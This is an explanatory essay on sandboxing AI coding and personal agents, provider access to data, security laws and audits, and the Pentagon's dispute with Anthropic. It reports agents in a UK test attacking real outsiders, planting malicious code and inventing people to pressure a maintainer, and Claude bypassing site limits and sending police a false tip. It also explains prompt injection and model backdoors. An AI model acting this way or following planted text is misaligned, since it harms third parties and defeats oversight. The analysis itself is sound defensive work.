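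Suppose a programmer who maintains the clinic's appointment software asks a coding agent to fix an error in the way the software displays dates. She runs the agent in a container on her own computer and shares one project folder with it. The container allows connections to three places: a site where programmers store code, a public library of software packages, and the provider's servers. She has forgotten that the folder contains a test file with the names and appointments of real patients.

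The agent program runs in the container, but the model runs on the provider's servers. The program sends her request to the model, which replies with an instruction to open a certain file. The program opens the file and sends back the contents, because the model can't work on text it hasn't received. This repeats until the model has fixed the error. If the agent opens the test file, the patients' names go to the provider, whose rules on storage and training then apply as they would to a chat.

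The container can't block this traffic without stopping the agent. If users restrict the network, Anthropic tells them to allow its address, or that of whichever company supplies the model. To keep the text away from every provider, the programmer would have to run an open-weight model on her own computer.

The container still gives her some privacy from the provider. The agent can't read her tax records in another folder, so it can't send them. If she had deleted the test file before starting, the provider would have received only her request and code. What she puts in the folder therefore matters more for privacy from the provider than how hard the container is to break.

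An outsider can also try to turn the agent against the programmer by planting instructions in a software package it downloads, such as an instruction to send any personal data it finds to the outsider's server. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the planted text along with her request and may not treat the two differently. The container would block a connection to the outsider's server, since that isn't one of the three permitted places. But Anthropic cautions that any setup with outgoing connections can still leak data the agent can read. Its example of a permission broad enough to allow this is access to GitHub, a very large code-storage site.

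The container protects her computer better than it protects the file. If the agent deleted everything in the folder, she could restore the project from a backup. But the agent could also alter the code in a harmful way, by mistake or because planted text misled it, and she might later run that code outside the container with her full access. Anthropic advises users to review writable folders after the agent has worked unattended.

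### When the provider also runs the sandbox

Both companies also offer to run the agent on machines they manage. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in isolated containers, so that the agent can't reach the user's system or unrelated data. Anthropic gives each cloud session of Claude Code a virtual machine with a default list of permitted sites. It keeps the user's GitHub login token outside that machine, which makes it harder for a misled agent to reveal the token.

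This arrangement is the safest of the three for the programmer's computer, because the agent isn't on it. But when the container was on her computer, the provider received only the files that the agent opened. Now that the provider hosts the agent in the cloud, it holds a copy of the whole project, including a test file that the agent may never open. It also writes the default network rules and runs the software that enforces them.

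| Question | Container on the programmer's computer | Virtual machine run by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Can planted text make the agent do harm? | Yes, within the shared folder and the permitted sites | Yes, within the uploaded project and the permitted sites |
| Can the agent harm her computer? | Not directly, unless the container fails; altered code might, if she runs it later | Not directly; altered code might, if she downloads and runs it |
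| What does the provider receive? | Her requests and whatever the agent reads | Her requests and the whole project, on a machine the provider controls |

In this setting, "isolated" means isolated from the user's computer and from other customers, but not from the provider. An organisation can run Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own machines instead of Anthropic's, and is then responsible for isolating them. The model still receives what the agent reads. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could hide that text from a host, but it wouldn't restrict what the agent does.

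### Permitted access and what an agent does with it

A sandbox's rules apply to locations, such as folders or websites. If the programmer permits a code-hosting site, the sandbox will let the agent post either a useful bug report or an abusive one there.

Both companies therefore add checks on individual actions. The user can approve each one, but people who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Codex can instead pass eligible requests to a second agent for review. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, replaces the approval prompt. Anthropic calls this "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and recommends a sandbox as well. The classifier can reject a bad action on a permitted site, but it can also misjudge an action. Blocking a site avoids that risk for the site because it stops every request,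 even those that look harmless.

These checks also don't cover everything an agent does inside the boundary. Under one common Codex setting, the agent asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, so nobody reviews what it does with the access it already has.

### The British test of July 2026

A government test showed how much an agent can attempt with the access its operators meant it to have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, in virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

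AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Customers can't get the models in that configuration.

AISI found that in ten runs, agents went beyond the challenge and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found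 no resulting real-world harm.

AISI stressed that this was "not a case of a model escaping" its sandbox. The virtual machines were meant to protect AISI's own systems, and no agent attacked those systems or tried to break out, so the test provides little evidence of how well the virtual machines would have resisted an attempt. The sandbox worked as configured but did not protect the maintainer, because the agents could reach him through the internet access AISI had given them.

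The design of the test was partly to blame. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. But in some runs Mythos 5 acted this way even though it had the information needed to solve the challenge as intended.

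One possible excuse is that the model thought everyone it met was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The replays can't show what the model took to be real in July, but they make an honest misunderstanding a less convincing explanation.

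Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment in another test, while Anthropic and Meta had run tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. In Anthropic's case, an error in an outside company's test environment had let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real systems three times.

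The distinction affects which remedy to choose. A stronger sandbox might have contained OpenAI's agents, and checking the connections might have prevented the accidents at Anthropic and Meta. AISI needed to make a different decision about what access to grant.

Martin thought the tests shared one failing: "they weren't being monitored". That is slightly too strong for AISI, whose general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. But AISI acknowledges that it had nothing built to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

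### Claude on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic published its own list of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

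Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing and used a form to tell the Philadelphia police that it had seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

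A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This could happen without a sandbox failure because the model had permission to use the website, and the form was part of it. The ban on destructive submissions should arguably have covered a false lead in a murder case, but the ban depended on the model classifying the submission as destructive, which it didn't do.

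In the cases involving restrictions, by contrast, Claude met a limit and went around it. Anthropic could make its own fetching tool enforce limits more strictly. But the fees and access tokens belonged to the website owners, who had not agreed to any test and had to rely on their own defences.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without a live connection, a model under evaluation can't send a false tip, however poor its judgement. But the suspension doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, where some of the incidents occurred.

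### Limiting damage whatever its cause

The best argument for sandboxes is that they can work even when nobody has predicted what will go wrong. Anthropic lists harmful software packages, compromised scripts, planted text and users tricked into running a dangerous command as threats. If the agent can't reach the payroll folder, none of these can make it delete the payroll, and neither can a mistake by the model. A filter for planted text would help against only one of these threats.

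File and network limits also support each other. An agent without network access can't send the private files it reads anywhere, and an agent that can see only one folder has little to send even with network access. Anthropic warns that removing either limit can undermine the other.

AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson from its incident, writing that test environments must "prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". It is adding the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations to its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Its staff will now have to justify each decision to grant internet access.

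A sandbox helped during the incident, though it wasn't one of AISI's. A member of the public who suspected the agent's code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment made for examining such code. This sandbox on the recipient's side protected that person from AISI's agent without relying on the agent to behave well.

Tighter limits make evaluations less realistic. Criminals who use a model won't disconnect it from the internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate what they could do. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". AISI hopes to keep much of the realism by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach. That seems a reasonable compromise when the agents need the internet mainly to download tools.

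### Agents that use a person's accounts

Personal agents are harder to confine because their users want them to act in the outside world. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reports that Dots can, on their own initiative, browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

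Suppose the doctor connects her email to such an agent and asks it to arrange a conference trip. An incoming message contains planted text telling the agent to forward her recent correspondence. Even if the agent runs on an isolated machine that cannot access her computer, it could still send a patient's letter to a stranger, because she gave it permission to send mail. The letter would arrive from her real address. The provider would also receive whatever mail the agent read, even if no outsider attacked it.

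The useful limits here apply to the account. She could let the agent read a travel folder but no other mail, write drafts but not send them, or spend up to a fixed amount. Each limit reduces what a misled or mistaken agent can do, but also removes some of the convenience she was paying for. A separate email account for travel would preserve more of that convenience, because the agent could work freely there without access to patients' letters.

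### The model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* reports that he also wanted an authorised person to always be able to stop a model mid-task.

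An agent, like an employee, works with access that the company has granted, so a firewall against outsiders won't stop either of them. Companies already limit powerful employees by granting only the access the job requires, keeping records that the employee can't edit, and having a second person approve large payments. These controls also work for agents, and they cover conduct that a sandbox doesn't restrict.

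Some restraints on employees have no clear equivalent for a model. An employee can lose a job or go to prison, and usually has a record that an employer can check. A model's behaviour may change when its provider updates it. A company may also run hundreds of copies of the same model, so planted text that misleads one could mislead the rest. A copy that reviews another's work may miss the same problems, which is a good reason to have a person or a different model approve the riskiest actions.

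The comparison also leaves out the company that supplies the model. An agent that relies on a remote model sends every document it opens to another business, which an ordinary employee doesn't do. Even if a hospital restricted its agent's permissions, recorded every action and kept someone ready to stop it, the provider would still receive each patient record the agent read.

Nadella's stop button depends on somebody noticing the problem. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert, but by then its agents had been acting against outsiders on and off for three days, since 25 July.

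## Laws, audits and the Pentagon case: who counts as the threat

A security law implies a threat model, because its wording determines which attackers a company must resist. Most of the texts that now govern AI security do not cover decisions by the company itself.

### Whom the rules name

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (European Commission, *Article 15*). A criminal hacker is plainly a third party, and the provider, which has to meet the requirement, is not. It is less clear whether a dishonest engineer on the provider's staff counts, because the article doesn't define "unauthorised third parties".

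The same paragraph also requires, where appropriate, measures against tampering with training data and attacks on confidentiality, without specifying who the attacker is. A careful provider would therefore guard against its own staff as well. But the paragraph does not limit what the provider itself may do with the system. The EU reasonably leaves most of that to its data protection law. This would mislead customers only if a vendor cited compliance with Article 15 as proof that it cannot misuse their data.

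Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

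Developers of those models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. A developer that follows the code must write down which attackers its security measures should stop. The list must include outsiders without state backing and "insider threats", a term the code extends to models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. But each developer writes its own goal, so it can name insiders and still exclude the most capable ones, as Anthropic does.

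California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", which clearly includes employees. As in Article 15, however, the wording applies only to unauthorised acts, so it doesn't cover a transfer approved by the company's leaders, who are the people who give authorisation. The framework must also address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and this covers some of the leaders' decisions.

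France's SecNumCloud, a security certification for cloud companies, is the exception. Section 19.6 of the current version addresses the risk that a cloud company will hand over customers' data because a foreign government lawfully orders it to, with no hacker or dishonest employee involved. The company must have its headquarters in the EU, non-European owners may hold only a limited share of it, and any non-European supplier must have no practical means of obtaining the data.

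ANSSI, which runs the scheme, says that confidential computing is "not sufficient on its own" to meet section 19.6. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can make it harder for an American-owned host to read a hospital's data, but it doesn't change who owns the host or which government can give it orders.

| Text | Attackers it names | Does it cover a decision by the company itself? | Status in December 2026 |
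|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "Unauthorised third parties" | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, security commitments | Outsiders without state backing, insiders (including models), and others the developer expects | Only if the developer chooses to include it | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53, on weights | "Internal or external parties" acting without authorisation | No, though other parts cover some internal uses | In force |
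| SecNumCloud, section 19.6 | Non-European owners and suppliers, and the governments behind them | Yes, where foreign control is the reason | In use; voluntary for most cloud companies |

### What a clean audit report certifies

If the clinic asks its chatbot provider for proof of security, it will probably receive a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant writes the report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, but the provider decides much of what the report covers. The provider's managers describe the system, set its boundaries and list their controls. They must include security, and can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over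 a period of months.

Suppose one of the provider's controls is that support staff may open a saved conversation only with a manager's approval. The accountant picks 25 occasions from the log when staff opened one, finds an approval for each, and reports no exceptions. The clinic now has good evidence that employees don't browse patient notes out of curiosity, although the provider did read a conversation in each of the 25 cases.

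Adding the confidentiality and privacy categories wouldn't change this. They test whether the provider handles data as it has promised, which it can do while still being able to read the data. The report may also leave out the cloud company that hosts the service, because accountants often "carve out" that company's controls. A customer who wants to know about those controls has to ask for the cloud company's own report.

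An auditor can examine the provider's own power if the terms of the audit allow it. NCC Group did so at Google, and its finding about "a whole organization" is more useful to a wary customer than a clean SOC 2 report. But Google commissioned that review and could have asked for a narrower one.

From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal about a developer's own power will depend on the standard that auditors apply. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its published framework can find broken commitments, but can't fault the company for ignoring an attacker that the framework leaves out.

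### Zoom, Ring and the Federal Trade Commission

Regulators can also act after a company has made a false claim, as the FTC did over Zoom's "end-to-end" encryption. In a November 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that Zoom had made the claim since at least 2016. Zoom held the keys for all customers except those who ran a separate product on their own servers, and some of the servers that held the keys were in China. The FTC also alleged that Zoom had left some recorded meetings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, although it had promised to encrypt them as soon as the meeting ended.

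Under the settlement, which became final in early 2021, Zoom had to run a security programme, submit it to an independent assessor every two years, and stop misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. It paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rebecca Slaughter, objected that it required Zoom to review risks to security but not risks to privacy. That was a serious weakness, since Zoom could have protected its servers perfectly from hackers and still held the keys to its users' meetings. By the time the settlement became final, Zoom had begun to offer meetings in which only the participants' devices held the keys.

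In 2023, the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of failing to stop hackers from taking over customers' accounts, letting employees and contractors watch private videos, and using videos to train algorithms without consent. These accusations involved threats from outsiders, insiders and the company itself, and each needed a different remedy. Stronger passwords, for example, would not have stopped Ring from training algorithms on customers' videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

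### A customer that feared its supplier

Zoom's and Ring's customers had trusted the provider too much. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, went to the other extreme and declared its AI provider, Anthropic, a threat to national security.

Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified information. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

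In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI made possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

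Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department issued its formal designation within a week. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

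Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the Department would be using a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic answered with a sworn account by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who said the company's part in the deployment ends once it supplies the model to the Department or a contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the Department's prompts. The model can't change by itself, and to change it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Department test before anyone uses it in operations. The version for national security users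 has a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything.

This account came from an interested party, but the government ran the systems and was well placed to contradict it. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence against it. Michael's position also changed. On 17 March he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but on 24 March he wrote only about the risk in updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that it feared Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version.

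By Ramasamy's account, the Department already had the protection from its provider that the clinic lacks. Anthropic could not read or keep the Department's prompts, or switch off the service. It also had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions and couldn't see whether the Department respected them, so it relied on the Department's promise.

### Two rulings on two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stresses that the laws are separate authorities. They differ on who can be a threat. The older law, which Lin applied, refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, secretly add harmful functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person" and adds the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate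 the design" of a product.

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She read the older law as aimed at covert acts, not at an open refusal to accept a contract term. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in that officials did not trust it. Lin pointed out that many technology suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

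Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Meanwhile, the government told the other court that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were separate actions (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

The second court, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague upheld the designation under the 2018 law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the central finding, that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. This fear is about how Anthropic builds the model, so proof that Anthropic can't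 reach a running copy would not have addressed it.

The majority had some facts to rely on. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, it noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority held that the Department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

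Lin had given similar facts less weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned one use of Claude in military operations, but chief executive Dario Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

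The majority's reading is easier to defend under the 2018 wording than under the older law. A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain orders has shaped its design, and a refusal at the wrong moment could harm soldiers whatever the supplier's motive. But "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress meant something more hostile than a product decision the customer dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

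Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", since the majority had upheld the designation on the ground that Anthropic met the definition.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the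 executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

### Which worries evidence could settle

Evidence could settle the government's first worry, that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. The Department can inspect its own network for connections to Anthropic, and can compare a fingerprint of the installed weights with that of the version it tested. If the fingerprints match and there is no connection, Anthropic has no way to change Claude during an operation. The Department can check this without relying on Anthropic's word, which may be why the claim disappeared from its case so quickly.

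Updates are harder. The Department can refuse a new version or test it for as long as it likes, and a fingerprint would then show that the approved version is in use. Testing is good at finding ordinary faults and open refusals, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in response to a cue the testers never try. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a model can be trained to hide such behaviour and that standard safety training may fail to remove it. Michael's worry about hidden backdoors therefore had a scientific basis. Inspecting the training data and records would reduce the risk, though nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a backdoor. But this applies to every supplier of a large model, so it was a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

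The fear that Anthropic would openly train a future Claude to refuse more military tasks was specific to the company, because it had published its views. Tests of today's model can't show what its maker will want next year. The Department could keep using a version it had already approved, but AI advances so quickly that the Department would soon fall behind. A contract could require Anthropic to give notice of new restrictions and keep supplying the old version, which would help as long as the company complied.

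The original argument was about whether a supplier may forbid its customer certain lawful uses. Each side understood the other's position, and no security safeguard could have settled the disagreement.

The Department could have avoided Anthropic's products without calling the company a saboteur. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The government replied in the California case that this would not keep Claude out of products made by the government's own contractors. Lin observed that Michael's memo never raised this concern and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. A new supplier might accept "all lawful uses", as Hegseth said others would, but it would have the same power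 over the design of its next model that worried the Department when Anthropic held it.
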